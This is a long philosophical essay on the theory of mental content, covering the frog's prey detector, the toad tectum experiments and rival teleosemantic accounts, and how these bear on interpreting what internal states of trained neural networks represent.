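# Tracking and Denotation: What Frogs, Words and Trained Models Represent

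## Tracking and denoting: two ways a state can relate to the world

A frog's visual system contains cells that fire when a fly passes, and their firing helps trigger the strike that catches it. The same cells fire when other small dark things pass. It's hard to say whether the cells represent flies, food, small dark moving things or specks of shade crossing the retina, because the recordings fit all four.

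Questions like this belong to the theory of mental content, the part of philosophy that asks why a state is about one thing rather than another, or about nothing. Many philosophers in the 1980s and 1990s looked for the answer in what Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Naturalizing intentionality*, call tracking theories. These theories hold that a state is about whatever it has the right physical relation to, and that nothing more is needed. Neuroscientists face the same question when they decide what to call a brain cell. So do researchers who study trained neural networks, because training shapes a network's internal activity but nobody labels the results.

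A state *tracks* a feature of the world when its occurrence depends reliably on that feature. The dependence can come from causation, correlation, or a function the state acquired by selection. Mendelovici and Bourget describe tracking about as loosely, as "detecting, carrying information about, or otherwise corresponding with" things in the environment. In this sense, a person's heart rate tracks how excited they are.

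*Denotation* is the relation between a term or representation and the thing, kind or property it stands for, and it determines which uses of the term are correct. "Horse" denotes horses, so applying the word to a cow is a mistake, however often people do it.

The *content* of a state is what the state represents, and so the condition under which it is right or wrong. Martinez, in a review of the philosopher Karen Neander's 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental*, also identifies content this way, at least as a first approximation. If the frog's cell denotes flies, then the content of a firing is roughly that a fly is there, and a firing at a scrap of leaf is a *misrepresentation*, because the state occurs while the thing it represents is absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who sees crumpled newspaper blowing down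 the street and takes it for a cat. The person is wrong because the target of the representation, the thing it is aimed at, is the newspaper, but the content is still *cat*.

Tracking comes in degrees, and one state can track many things at once. Denotation should pick out one of them and allow for error. Tracking theorists hypothesize that some narrow kind of tracking can meet these requirements, but most of the difficulty is specifying which kind.

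### The invented frog

In the simplest exact definition, a state R tracks a feature F when F is more likely given R than it is overall, that is, when Pr(F | R) > Pr(F).

The philosopher Fred Dretske's 1981 theory demanded much more. As Artiga and Sebastián explain in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, R carried information about S only if R made S certain, given fixed background conditions that did not make S certain by themselves. Such certainty is very rare in nature. And if R can't occur without S, a state that represents whatever it carries information about can never be wrong. Requiring only that R raise the probability of S solves both problems, but then a state carries information about almost everything. Activity in the eye's light receptors raises the probability that light is striking the retina, but also that the day is sunny and that the shops are open.

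In an invented example, a frog takes 1,000 glances. A small dark moving object is present in 100 of them, and 95 of these objects are flies and 5 are scraps of leaf. The cell fires for all 100 objects and for 2 shadows that cast the same pattern on the retina, for a total of 102 firings.

| Candidate | Glances where it is present | Chance of it, given firing | Chance of firing, given it |
|---|---|---|---|
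| Fly | 95 | 93% | 100% |
| Small dark moving object | 100 | 98% | 100% |
| Matching retinal pattern | 102 | 100% | 100% |

The cell tracks all three by a wide margin, since a fly appears in only 9.5% of glances overall. Anyone who wants a single answer might pick the candidate most likely to be present when the cell fires, which here is the retinal pattern. The correlation coefficient gives the same order (1, 0.99 and 0.96). The last column doesn't favor the fly either, since it shows a tie only because the invented cell never misses. If a few flies passed without casting the usual pattern, the chance of firing given a fly would drop below 100%, while the chance given the retinal pattern would stay at 100%.

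So if a state represents its best correlate, its content shifts inward, towards the retina. Eliasmith in 2000 and Usher in 2001 each proposed, roughly, that a neural state represents the thing with which it has the strongest statistical dependence. Artiga and Sebastián object that such theories assign contents too close to the nerve endings. They give the example of a brain region that most neuroscientists take to represent faces. Its activity normally depends more strongly on earlier activity in the thalamus than on faces, so the theories imply that it represents the thalamus.

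Their second complaint may be more damaging. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. Suppose a predator's alarm state responds to 60% of each, and that droneflies outnumber bees by six to four. Droneflies then trigger most of the alarms. If the bees also evolve to look a little less like they do now, droneflies become the best trigger as well, and the state now represents droneflies. Its content would therefore depend on the size and appearance of insect populations, which seem the wrong sort of thing to determine it. A defender could accept this result, and Rupert, who holds a related theory, seems at one point to lean that way about a similar case. But that would leave unexplained why the predator refuses a harmless meal that it has correctly identified.

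In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober tested whether a cleverer use of the probabilities would do better. They took eight basic theories (two of them equivalent) that use only causal candidates and their probabilities, and added 240 hybrids. Each theory had to allow a state to mean X rather than "X or Y", and to allow it to mean an object in the world rather than an earlier or later link in the same causal chain. The tests were lenient, since a theory could pass with one suitable set of probabilities, however unrealistic. Some theories passed one test, but none passed both.

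If a theory selects the candidate that is most probable given the state, adding an "or" never lowers a candidate's score, because "fly or shadow" is true whenever "fly" is. Selecting the candidate that makes the state most probable removes this bias toward disjunctions. But a fly affects the cell only through the retina, so the retinal pattern predicts firing at least as well as the fly does.

Roche and Sober also discuss a referee's reply that real flies cast different patterns from different angles. Suppose the 102 firings came from three patterns, with 34 firings each. Each pattern then has a 33% probability given firing, well below the fly's 93%. But the probability that one of the three patterns was present is again 100%, and the probability of a small dark moving object is still higher than that of a fly.

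### Horses, and cows at night

If a mental state means whatever reliably triggers it, it can never be in error. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this problem famous and called it the disjunction problem. Suppose a person has a mental state, HORSE, that reliably occurs when they see horses and also when they see cows on a dark night. On this view, HORSE means "horse or cow on a dark night". A person who sees a cow on a dark night and calls it a horse has therefore made no error, because the cow fits that meaning.

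Mendelovici and Bourget argue that the theory fails because it can't distinguish someone who has a single concept for mice and rats from someone who has a concept of mice and sometimes mistakes a rat for one. They don't object to disjunctive contents in themselves, since somebody might well have the single concept. Dretske's early remedy was to say that a state gets its content from whatever causes it while the learner is acquiring it, and that later slips count as errors. Fodor replied that a cow on a dark night can cause HORSE during this learning period too.

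The problem can also arise without an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one man's talk about his childhood dog reminds another man of his childhood cat. Neither man has mistaken one thing for another, but because talk of dogs has caused a CAT thought, the simple causal theory has to include talk of dogs in the meaning of CAT.

Two further kinds of uncertainty remain even when every firing is a success. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* explains them with the dragonfly, which has neurons that fire only when a small target moves across the right part of its view. The dragonfly then catches its prey about 95% of the time. For simplicity, we will assume that all its prey are mosquitoes.

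*Vertical indeterminacy* is uncertainty over which property of an object the state represents. The dragonfly's prey is a mosquito, but it is also food, small, dark and not poisonous. In the dragonfly's surroundings these properties are co-extensive, or nearly so, meaning that they occur together there, though they could occur separately elsewhere. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a similar worry about a foreign word that might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts". *Horizontal indeterminacy* is uncertainty over which link in the causal chain the state represents, such as the mosquito or the pattern of light it throws on the eye. The invented frog's state is vertically indeterminate between "fly" and "small dark moving object", and horizontally indeterminate between either of these and the retinal pattern.

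One could stop the argument by saying that the state represents all of these at once. Artiga replies that a theory can avoid indeterminacy and still be terrible. Neander's example was a theory on which every mental state represents that today is Tuesday, which gives each state exactly one content but is useless. A good theory therefore also has to meet an adequacy requirement, under which the contents it assigns can't depart wildly and systematically from common sense and working science. Artiga thinks "black, small, nutritious, non-poisonous, fitness-enhancing mosquito" fails that requirement, though he allows that some philosophers will think it merely borderline.

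The requirement rules out Tuesday as a content, but it doesn't settle whether a frog's state means "fly" or "food", because common sense gives no firm answer there and the scientists disagree. Some philosophers conclude that simple states have indeterminate contents. We can't rule this out in advance, and it is easier to accept for a frog than for a person thinking about horses.

### What a state is for

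Biology might supply a standard of correctness if statistics alone can't. A trait's *selected function* is the effect that led natural selection, learning or training to keep it. Salivary glands have the function of secreting saliva because doing so helped their owners' ancestors. A heart both pumps and thumps, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping, so it counts as malfunctioning.

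*Teleosemantics* is the family of theories that explain content in terms of such functions. On a simple version, a state represents flies if selection preserved the mechanism behind it because that mechanism produced the state when flies were present. Firing at a shadow is then a malfunction, or at least a failure to perform the function, so the frog can be wrong however common shadows are. Some versions focus on the *producer* of a signal, the mechanism that generates it, and others on the *consumer*, the mechanism that acts on it. Focusing on the consumer helps with horizontal indeterminacy. A dragonfly's flight muscles and gut could do their jobs only if a mosquito was there, since a pattern of light would not have fed the dragonfly. Artiga thinks vertical indeterminacy remains, because being food, being small and being a mosquito all help explain why the catch benefited the dragonfly.

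The best-known difficulty with relying on history is Swampman, an exact copy of a person accidentally created by lightning in a swamp. Swampman has no ancestors and no past, so on strict versions of the theory none of its states is about anything, although it talks and behaves like the original. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this with language models, which also lack evolutionary ancestors. They favour the philosopher Nicholas Shea's more relaxed view, on which functions can also come from learning and design. On this view, Swampman would start with no settled contents and acquire them through feedback from the world. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, sees a lasting tension in all backward-looking theories between giving states determinate contents and allowing those states to be wrong.

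An online dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part I*, applies the teleosemantic idea to neural networks. An activation pattern might represent horses because training optimised it to fire for horses, even if it sometimes fires for cows. One reader objected that perhaps nobody's ancestors ever met a cow at night, in which case selection never acted against mistaking one for a horse, and nothing in the history makes that response a malfunction. Another doubted that training puts pressure on any single component, since a network could recognise objects well with parts that each respond to some bizarre mixture, provided it had enough of them and they fitted together. These objections don't refute the approach, but they make the function of a particular part much harder to establish than the function of a heart.

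### Carrying information and using it

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) divides the main ideas about content into *information* principles and *use* principles. Information principles concern what is upstream of a state, and hold that the state represents what it carries information about under the relevant conditions. Use principles concern what is downstream, namely the processing and behaviour that the state drives. For the frog, information concerns what makes the cell fire, and use concerns the strike and the swallowing.

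Each principle has a matching laboratory method. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a chosen property from a network's internal activity. If it can identify pictures of cats from the activity they produce, the activity carries information about cats. In an *intervention*, researchers change the internal activity and observe the effects downstream. If amplifying some pattern makes a system talk about cats or seek them out, that is evidence about how the system uses the pattern. Chalmers reports a widespread belief that neither principle can give a complete theory. The information principle suits perception but explains less about concepts such as addition or democracy. The use principle handles abstract concepts better, but it often doesn't settle which of several contents a state has.

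In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, survey what their fields mean by "representation" and distinguish four things that people easily confuse.

- A state **carries information** when it depends statistically on something in the world.
- The information is **useful** when it bears on the system's goals. For a rat looking for food in a maze, the route is useful and the texture of the walls usually isn't, unless the rat might climb out.
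- It is in a **usable format** when the rest of the system could read it. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but in a form that takes a lot of further processing to extract.
- It is **actually used** when it makes a causal difference downstream. In a task where a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many neurons may carry information about direction. Interventions on one visual area change the monkey's decisions, which is why researchers credit that area with representing motion.

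If carrying information were enough for representation, representations would be everywhere and none could be mistaken. Baker and colleagues describe a person in prism glasses who reaches to the wrong side of a cup. The statistical link between the scene and the visual system is as strong as it was without the glasses, so on this view nothing has been misrepresented. The view also doesn't give each state a single content. On this view, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, all at once.

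Adding a goal makes error possible. If brain activity for faces also occurs when someone looks at an electrical outlet, it carries information about "face or outlet". Once a researcher supposes that the activity serves to identify other people, responding to the outlet counts as a mistake. But the researcher chose that goal, and Baker and colleagues concede that usefulness alone can't settle disputes over which goal is right. Showing that the brain actually uses the activity doesn't settle what it represents either. Neuroscientists have known for decades that part of the frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and controls the strike at prey, and they still debate what that activity represents.

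People who study neural networks have started to build these distinctions into their standards of evidence. The philosopher Harding counts a pattern of activity as representing a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the pattern could at least in principle misrepresent. The third condition is disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it as a test for representation, and Chalmers regards it as a condition that a good theory should satisfy, not as something that helps to fix content. The second condition, use, is less disputed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes it one of five principles and notes that earlier researchers were tempted to argue from what a probe could recover without showing that the model used it.

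Use alone still doesn't determine whether a network represents cats or cat-shaped things, an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025). Williams and colleagues also warn that researchers use the word "feature" both for a direction or unit inside a network and for the property in the world that it supposedly stands for. The direction or unit is the vehicle and the property is the content, and a researcher can locate the vehicle precisely but be wrong about the content.

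Landau and Keren argue that agreement between models can't determine what the models' states denote. They are replying to Huh and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that large models are converging on a shared picture of one underlying reality, because bigger and better models increasingly agree on which inputs are similar to which. Two frogs with identical cells would agree perfectly, but that wouldn't settle whether the cells denote flies or small dark things. Part of the agreement between models may also be due to chance. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that chance correlations increase as models grow. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared, though some more local agreement remained.

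For any state, then, in a frog or in a language model, there are three questions to answer:

1. What does the state track, and how closely? Recordings and probes can answer this, and the answer will nearly always be a list.
2. What does the state denote, if it denotes anything? An answer has to say when the state would be wrong, and what makes it wrong.
3. What would decide between the rival answers? Sometimes an experimenter can separate properties that normally occur together, or alter the state and watch what follows. Sometimes the dispute turns on the history of selection or training. And sometimes two answers predict the same result in every test anyone has thought of, in which case there may be no fact for a better experiment to find.

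## The frog's prey detector: flies, food or small dark moving things

The philosophical dispute about the frog goes back to an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) described in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. Earlier researchers had tested eyes with small spots of light and found that each fibre of the optic nerve responds to changes of light in one patch of the retina, its *receptive field*. Some fibres responded when the spot came on, some when it went off, and some both times.

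Lettvin and colleagues doubted that a spot of light was the right thing to show a frog. Frogs hunt by sight but barely notice things that keep still, and a frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. It will also leap at any object about the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, including a dangled bit of meat. So the researchers decided to show frogs a wide range of things, including what they eat and what they flee from, and to work out what the ones that drew a response had in common.

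### Inside the aluminium hemisphere

The researchers opened a small flap of bone in each frog's skull to expose either the optic nerve or the part of the brain where the nerve ends, then inserted a fine metal electrode to record the activity of single fibres. The frog lay stretched on a cork platform under a moist cloth, a position in which frogs stay still. Its eye faced the inside of an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across, with a matte grey surface. The researchers attached magnets to small objects and moved them over this surface with a larger magnet on the outside. They measured each object's size as the angle it covered at the frog's eye. One degree was slightly less than an eighth of an inch on the hemisphere.

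They found four main groups of fibres, each performing its own operation on the image:

- **Sustained contrast detectors** fire when a sharp edge moves into their field, and they go on firing if it stops there. The shape of the edge makes no difference.
- **Net convexity detectors** fire for small dark objects with a curved boundary or a corner.
- **Moving edge detectors** fire for any distinguishable edge, but only while it moves.
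- **Net dimming detectors** fire when the light falls, and most strongly when it falls at the centre of their field.

The convexity detectors, the ones philosophers argue about, respond to an object of 3 degrees or less that passes through the field. If the object stops inside the field, they keep firing, but a tenth of a second of darkness silences them until something moves again. A straight edge has no effect. When a dark square 8 degrees wide moved through a field about 7 degrees wide, the fibre stayed silent if a side went first and fired well if a corner did. Jerky movement worked better than smooth. Objects lighter than the background produced almost no response unless they cast a slight shadow.

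In another test, the researchers waved a large colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view, about seven inches from the eye. The fibre did not respond. They then used a magnet to move a fly-sized object, 1 degree across, over the photograph, and got an excellent response. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the response disappeared. The fibre therefore responded to a small object moving against its background.

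Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they had been tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", and asked whether anyone could better describe a system for detecting a bug within reach. But in the same paper they gave a general rule that what a fibre measures should be named after whatever quality excites it most. By that rule, the convexity fibre measures something like the presence of a small, dark, curved thing that moves in jerks, with no reference to insects. The word "bug" comes instead from their point that a frog needs its vision to get food and avoid predators. Most later theories develop one of these two approaches.

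The frogs lay still during the recordings, so the experiment showed what makes the fibres fire but not what effect the firing has. The claim that these fibres guide the strike was a reasonable guess based on how frogs behave.

### From the optic nerve to the toad's brain

The fibres end in the *tectum*, a visual region in the roof of the midbrain, where each of the four groups forms its own layer and its own map of the retina. Lettvin and colleagues also recorded from a few cells deeper in the tectum. None behaved like the optic nerve fibres, and the smallest receptive field was over 30 degrees wide. So the brain processes the signals much further before a frog strikes.

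The German neuroscientist Jörg-Peter Ewert followed this processing in the common toad. Toads prefer a stripe moving lengthwise, like a worm, to the same stripe moving sideways, which Ewert called an "antiworm". In *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, Ewert, Borchers and Wietersheim (1978) asked which cells share this preference. They started with a black square 2.5 mm wide, which takes up 2 degrees at 70 mm from the eye, and stretched it up to ten times its length, either along the direction of movement or across it. A toad that notices possible prey first turns towards it, so they counted how often 20 toads turned towards each stripe. They then correlated these curves with the firing of six classes of cell in paralysed toads, where a correlation of 1 would mean that a cell's curve has exactly the same shape as the toads' curve.

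| Cell class | Location | Correlation for worms | Correlation for antiworms |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Retina | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| R3 | Retina | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| R4 | Retina | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| TH3 | Thalamus and pretectum | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| T5(1) | Tectum | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| T5(2) | Tectum | 0.9 | 0.9 |

All the cell classes matched the toads equally well for worms, so only the antiworms distinguished between the classes. The T5(2) cells, now usually written T5.2, matched best. Their lead over the R2 cells of the retina is small and would be weak evidence by itself, but lesion experiments strengthen the case. When experimenters cut the connections from the pretectum, a neighbouring region that normally inhibits the tectum, the T5.2 cells lost much of their selectivity for worm-like stripes, and so did the toads' hunting. The toads even tried to catch prey when their own movement had shifted the image on the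 retina.

Given these results, the best candidate for a "prey" state is in the tectum rather than the eye, at least in toads. The toad's retina begins sorting stimuli, as Lettvin and colleagues had concluded for the frog, but the tectum combines signals from several kinds of retinal cell with inhibition from elsewhere. Other animals may divide this processing differently. In young zebrafish, *A dedicated visual pathway for prey detection in larval zebrafish* reports that some fibres from the retina already respond selectively to prey-like stimuli. *From perception to behavior*, a review of later work on these fish, adds that destroying retinal cells tuned to particular sizes abolishes responses in the tectum.

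Identifying the relevant cell leaves open what it represents. Ewert and colleagues wrote that the activity of T5.2 cells reflects, to a good approximation, the probability that a stimulus "fits the category prey". But they also said that the cells have no "worm-specificity", and a moving stripe of cardboard excites them too. A toad's T5.2 cell therefore raises the same question as the frog's fibre, with "worm-shaped thing moving lengthwise" in place of "small dark moving thing".

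### Whether selection can choose between flies and dots

Fodor argued in 1990 that the frog's evolutionary history can't settle what its prey detector represents, as a defender of teleosemantics would expect it to. In a pond where every small dark moving thing is a fly, and every fly is small, dark and moving, one biologist could describe the detector as a device for catching flies and another as a device for catching small dark moving things. The frog swallows the same number of flies and leaves the same number of offspring under either description. Natural selection depends on those numbers, so it gives no reason to prefer one description over the other.

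Frogs also snap at lead pellets thrown to them, and whether this is a mistake depends on what the detector represents. If it represents flies, the frog has mistaken the pellet for a fly, but if it represents small dark moving things, the frog has detected the pellet correctly, even though the pellet isn't food.

A common reply is that selection is always *for* one property and not for others that merely accompany it. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with a child's toy, a tube of balls with a series of sieves inside. When the child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and in this toy the smallest balls are all green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because size determines which balls pass through the holes and colour makes no difference. So properties that always occur together can still differ in what they cause.

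This reply defeats the simplest version of Fodor's argument, which treats properties that occur together as interchangeable. We can check how far it gets by removing one property at a time. If flies had contained no nourishment, the frogs' cells would have fired as before, but the frogs would have starved. If flies had been just as nourishing but too pale for the cells to respond to, the frogs would also have starved. So, unlike the colour of the balls, both properties made a difference to the frogs' survival, darkness by enabling them to catch flies and nourishment by sustaining them afterwards.

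The distinction therefore rules out properties that played no part in selection, but leaves at least two that did. Artiga also rejects it as a solution to the indeterminacy problem. Saying that selection was "for" catching food doesn't solve the problem, because selection was also for responding to small dark things, which was how the frogs caught their food.

Fodor sometimes put the problem in terms of stranger properties, such as being a fly or a pellet. Since there were no pellets in the ancestral pond, everything there that was a fly or a pellet was a fly. Artiga follows Kim Sterelny in setting this version aside, because one could just as well use "fly or flying pig". Explaining what is wrong with such artificial properties is a problem for all of philosophy, and a theory of content shouldn't have to solve it alone.

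### Frog food

The philosopher Ruth Millikan chooses between the remaining properties by looking at the consumer of the signal, which in the frog is the mechanism that snaps the tongue. The derivation goes like this:

1. Selection kept the snapping mechanism because it caught things that fed the frog.
2. Consider the past occasions on which it did so and thereby helped the frog's ancestors to survive.
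3. Take it as given that the detector fired on those occasions, and ask what else had to be true for the snap to succeed in its usual way.
4. That condition is what the firing represents.

Millikan calls the account in step 3 a "Normal explanation", and the content comes from the least detailed one. This leaves out background conditions that a full explanation would mention, such as gravity staying constant. Step 3 also excludes the pattern of light on the retina, which, as Artiga explains, contributed to the catch only by making the cell fire.

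In 1990 Millikan concluded that the frog's state is supposed to correspond to the presence of an edible bug, and by 1991 that the firing "means frog food". The change follows from her method. Bugs were useful to the frog because they were nourishing, so the condition that explains the frog's success is nourishment, in whatever form it came. On either version, firing in response to a pellet is an error, as most people would expect.

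Neander objected that the method gives contents even more specific than food. Millikan had said that a male hoverfly's mate detector represents female hoverflies, because successful matings explain why the detector exists. But matings with infertile females don't explain why it exists, and neither do matings with females that a bird eats soon afterwards. By Millikan's method, the detector should represent something like fertile females that nothing will eat soon. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, gives a similar example from vervet monkeys, which have an alarm call for leopards. Climbing a tree saved a monkey's life only if the leopard was hungry or had cubs to feed, so the call should mean a leopard that is hungry or has cubs to feed.

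Millikan's answer was that the producer must also be sensitive to natural signs of the condition, and the hoverfly's detector has no signs of fertility to respond to. This seems the right sort of restriction, but Withrington argues that Millikan's notion of sensitivity requires only a correlation. On the occasions that mattered for selection, the females were fertile, so the detector's firing did correlate with fertility. The restriction would need to be stronger to exclude fertility from what the detector represents.

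Millikan also faces the opposite difficulty, because she sometimes accepts contents that other people find just as odd. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus that like the colour red and climb a red hilltop every day. The liking for red spread because their predators, the snorfs, never go up there. Millikan accepts that the kimus' state represents a snorf-free area. But a kimu couldn't tell a snorf from anything else, and nothing in its behaviour suggests it has snorfs in mind. Withrington reasonably asks why "snorf-free area" is acceptable and "fertile female" isn't.

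### Small dark moving things

Neander's theory instead looks at the system that produces a sensory state. The state represents a property if that system has the function of producing it *in response to* that property. A response is caused by particular properties of a thing. A fly makes the frog's cell fire because it is small, dark and moving. Its food value plays no causal role, since a fly with none would have the same effect. The cell therefore represents a small dark moving thing or, in a toad, something of the right shape moving in the right direction.

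The pattern on the retina also makes the cell fire, so Neander needs a further step to exclude it as what the cell represents. In her 2017 book, she appeals to the difference between a means and an end. The visual system responds to patterns on the retina as a means of responding to objects in front of the frog, not vice versa.

On Neander's theory, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has represented it correctly. Neander can defend this by pointing out that the frog's eye and brain are working normally. The snap fails because its function is to feed the frog, and the pellet isn't food. The frog can still misrepresent, for instance if a damaged cell fires when nothing is there, but the theory implies that frogs misrepresent much less often than most descriptions of them suggest.

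A critic can object that this theory describes what triggers the frog's snap but leaves out what the frog is after. Explaining why the frog snaps at a small dark moving thing and not at a large pale one eventually requires mentioning food. Neander would reply that food explains why frogs evolved such a detector, which is a different question from what the detector represents on a particular occasion.

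### Every property at once, or the one that explains the others

The philosopher Nicholas Agar and others have suggested that the state represents all the candidates together, so nobody needs to choose between them. Artiga objects that this gives the frog an absurdly long and unnatural content, but that is partly a matter of taste. The view also has the awkward consequence that every property added to the content gives the frog another way to be wrong. If the content is "small, dark, moving, nourishing fly", the frog is wrong about a dangled bit of meat because it isn't a fly, and wrong about a living fly without food value because it isn't nourishing.

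A more careful version would keep the contents separate, using "small dark moving thing" to explain why a pellet sets off the strike and "food" to explain why striking was usually worthwhile. Withrington allows something like this for contents that describe the stages of visual processing, but insists that a theory must still specify what the animal recognises. However, a pellet fits the first content and not the second, so anyone who accepts both must either say that the same firing is correct in one respect and mistaken in another or, like Bergman, accept that some representations are indeterminate.

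For the dragonfly that eats only mosquitoes, Millikan's method leaves "mosquito", "food", "small" and "not poisonous" as candidates. "Not poisonous" might be excluded as the mere absence of a problem, but Artiga doubts that similar arguments could exclude the rest. Artiga prefers to look for one property that explains the others.

These properties don't occur together by chance, however. A mosquito is small and nourishing because of how mosquitoes develop and live, and neither property explains the other. In 2013 Manolo Martínez used this asymmetry to argue that such states represent biological kinds. He treated a kind as a *homeostatic property cluster*, a group of properties that keep occurring together because some underlying process maintains them. According to Withrington, Artiga's "explanation-based" theory extends the strategy to cases where no such process holds the properties together.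 The dragonfly's state then represents a mosquito, and the state of a frog that eats only flies represents a fly.

This fits the way people ordinarily talk about frogs, and it counts snapping at a pellet as an error without turning the content into "food". It is harder to apply to a realistic diet. A frog eats flies, beetles and worms, and no single species explains why all of these are small and nourishing. "Small animal" might explain it, but it is a much looser kind than "mosquito", and looser kinds explain less. It is also unclear why content should depend on this sort of explanation at all. The unity of mosquitoes as a kind is a fact about mosquitoes, and the dragonfly's brain would work the same way if its prey had been an accidental mixture of small nourishing things.

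### Combining benefit and cause

Withrington (2024), in *Frogs recognize prey*, combines Millikan's concern with benefits and Neander's concern with causes. The argument begins with a point of Neander's, that the tongue-snapping mechanism has several functions, each of which it performs by performing another. In a frog that eats only flies, the mechanism:

- catches nourishing things,
- by catching flies,
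- by catching small moving objects,
- by snapping at small moving images on the retina.

Each line gives a condition that must hold for the frog to succeed: from top to bottom, there must be something nourishing, a fly, a small moving object and a suitable image. The higher conditions matter more for explaining why the mechanism evolved. Withrington's rule is to choose the highest condition that also normally causes the detector to fire. This rules out nourishment, because the detector isn't sensitive to it. Withrington thinks a fly qualifies, because a living fly moves under its own power and so produces the moving image that sets off the cell. On this view, the state represents a fly or, in a frog with a normal diet, a prey animal.

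The rule prevents the move from flies to food without reducing the signal's content to dots. It also handles the hoverfly and the leopard, since neither fertility nor hunger sets off the signal. But its success depends largely on whether flies pass the causal test. Withrington argues against nourishment by pointing out that a frog can starve among motionless food. But it would also starve among motionless flies, so this fact counts as much against "fly" as against "food". A pellet also sets off the cell, though it is neither a fly nor nourishing.

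Withrington's better argument is that the fly is among the causes of the firing on the occasions that mattered. But if we can trace those causes back from the movement to the living fly, we could also trace them to the muscle and stored energy that drive its wings, which are part of what feeds the frog. Withrington could reply that wings beat because of how muscle works, not because frogs can digest it. This may be enough to keep "nourishing for frogs" out of the content, but much of the answer then depends on a fine judgement about which causes count.

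The proposals so far also give different results for particular cases. In the table, the pellet, the meat and the fly are all small, dark and moving. The last case is an imaginary fly that could not nourish a frog.

| What the state represents | Lead pellet | Dangled meat | Living fly without food value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food | Error | Correct | Error |
| Small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct | Correct |
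| Fly | Error | Error | Correct |
| All of these together | Error | Error | Error |

No two rows are the same, so the proposals make different claims. But every proposal predicts that the frog will snap in all three cases, and it does.

### Using biology as the judge

Philosophers have often filled in a table like this by intuition, and their intuitions differ. In *How Frogs See the World*, Peter Schulte instead suggests testing a theory of content empirically, by whether it gives animals the contents that our best scientific explanations of their behaviour require. He argues that Millikan's theory fails this test with frogs because it leaves out "small, dark and moving", which the explanations require, and includes "frog food", which they don't.

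This seems clearly better than relying on intuition. To explain why a toad turns towards a strip of cardboard, biologists have to mention the strip's shape and movement, which the toad's behaviour follows closely whether or not there is anything to eat. They refer to the food value of prey when they explain how the behaviour evolved.

Withrington uses nearly the same test and gets a different result. Biologists explaining hunting usually say that the animal recognises *prey*. Ewert wrote of a toad interpreting an artificial stimulus "as a prey animal", and David Ingle, who studied frogs, described cells in the tectum as having prey-detecting functions. On Withrington's reading, a toad recognises a prey animal by the size and movement of the stimulus, and toads evolved this ability because it got them nourishment. Withrington thinks Neander and Schulte have mistaken the means of recognition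 for the thing recognised.

The quotations support Withrington on what biologists say, but it is less clear that they settle what the toad represents. Ewert and Ingle were not choosing their words to distinguish prey animals from food or from worm-shaped objects. Ingle also wrote of the mechanisms "by which food is recognized", and Withrington has to explain that "food" there means prey. Lettvin and colleagues called the same fibres convexity detectors and, a few pages later, were tempted to call them "bug perceivers". To settle the question, the test would have to show that replacing "prey" with "small moving thing" makes an explanation worse, not just that scientists tend to prefer one term.

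Millikan has since tentatively proposed a different answer in *Teleosemantics and the Frogs*, which Millikan's *Curriculum Vitae* lists as published online in 2023 and in print in February 2024. As Withrington reports it, the article suggests that the frog's state may represent an *affordance*, an opportunity for action, rather than a fly, food or a small dark object. The action here is catching and swallowing, and Millikan calls the affordance "no-choice". The reason is that nothing downstream in the frog uses information about what the thing is, so the state doesn't represent what it is.

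This is still a consumer-based theory, and it meets half of Schulte's complaint, since the content no longer includes "frog food". Withrington responds with a dilemma. A frog can catch and swallow a pellet, so if the state represents only the opportunity to do that, it is not in error about the pellet. If Millikan adds that the opportunity must be of the kind that fed the frog's ancestors, the content includes food again. Millikan might accept the first option, in which case the new view would agree with Neander's about pellets, but for quite different reasons.

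### What further experiments could and couldn't settle

Some of these disagreements depend on facts about frogs and toads that biologists can investigate. One is which cells guide the strike, and the toad experiments have already changed the answer. Another is whether the relevant state follows the image on the retina or the object itself. Ewert and colleagues note that hunting toads respond to an object's real size, although its image shrinks with distance. In paralysed toads, however, the cells' firing depended on the size of the image. In 1978 nobody had the measurements to show how the toad's brain gets from image size to real size. A cell that followed real size across different distances would be a poor candidate for representing a retinal pattern, on almost any theory.

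Millikan's recent suggestion also rests partly on the factual claim that nothing in the frog makes use of what kind of thing it is about to catch. But frogs use different capture movements for prey that look different. This may involve other cells, in which case Millikan could still be right about the original cell. Recordings could show whether other cells are involved.

Learning may also affect what toads treat as prey. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, found that toads at first respond about equally to various worm-like patterns. After seeing one of them repeatedly, a toad loses interest in it but may still respond to another. This may keep toads from wasting effort on leaves that move in the wind. Toads fed by hand, by contrast, can come to treat the moving hand as prey. If experience changes what sets off the state, a theory based on functions has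 to include the history of the individual toad as well as that of its species.

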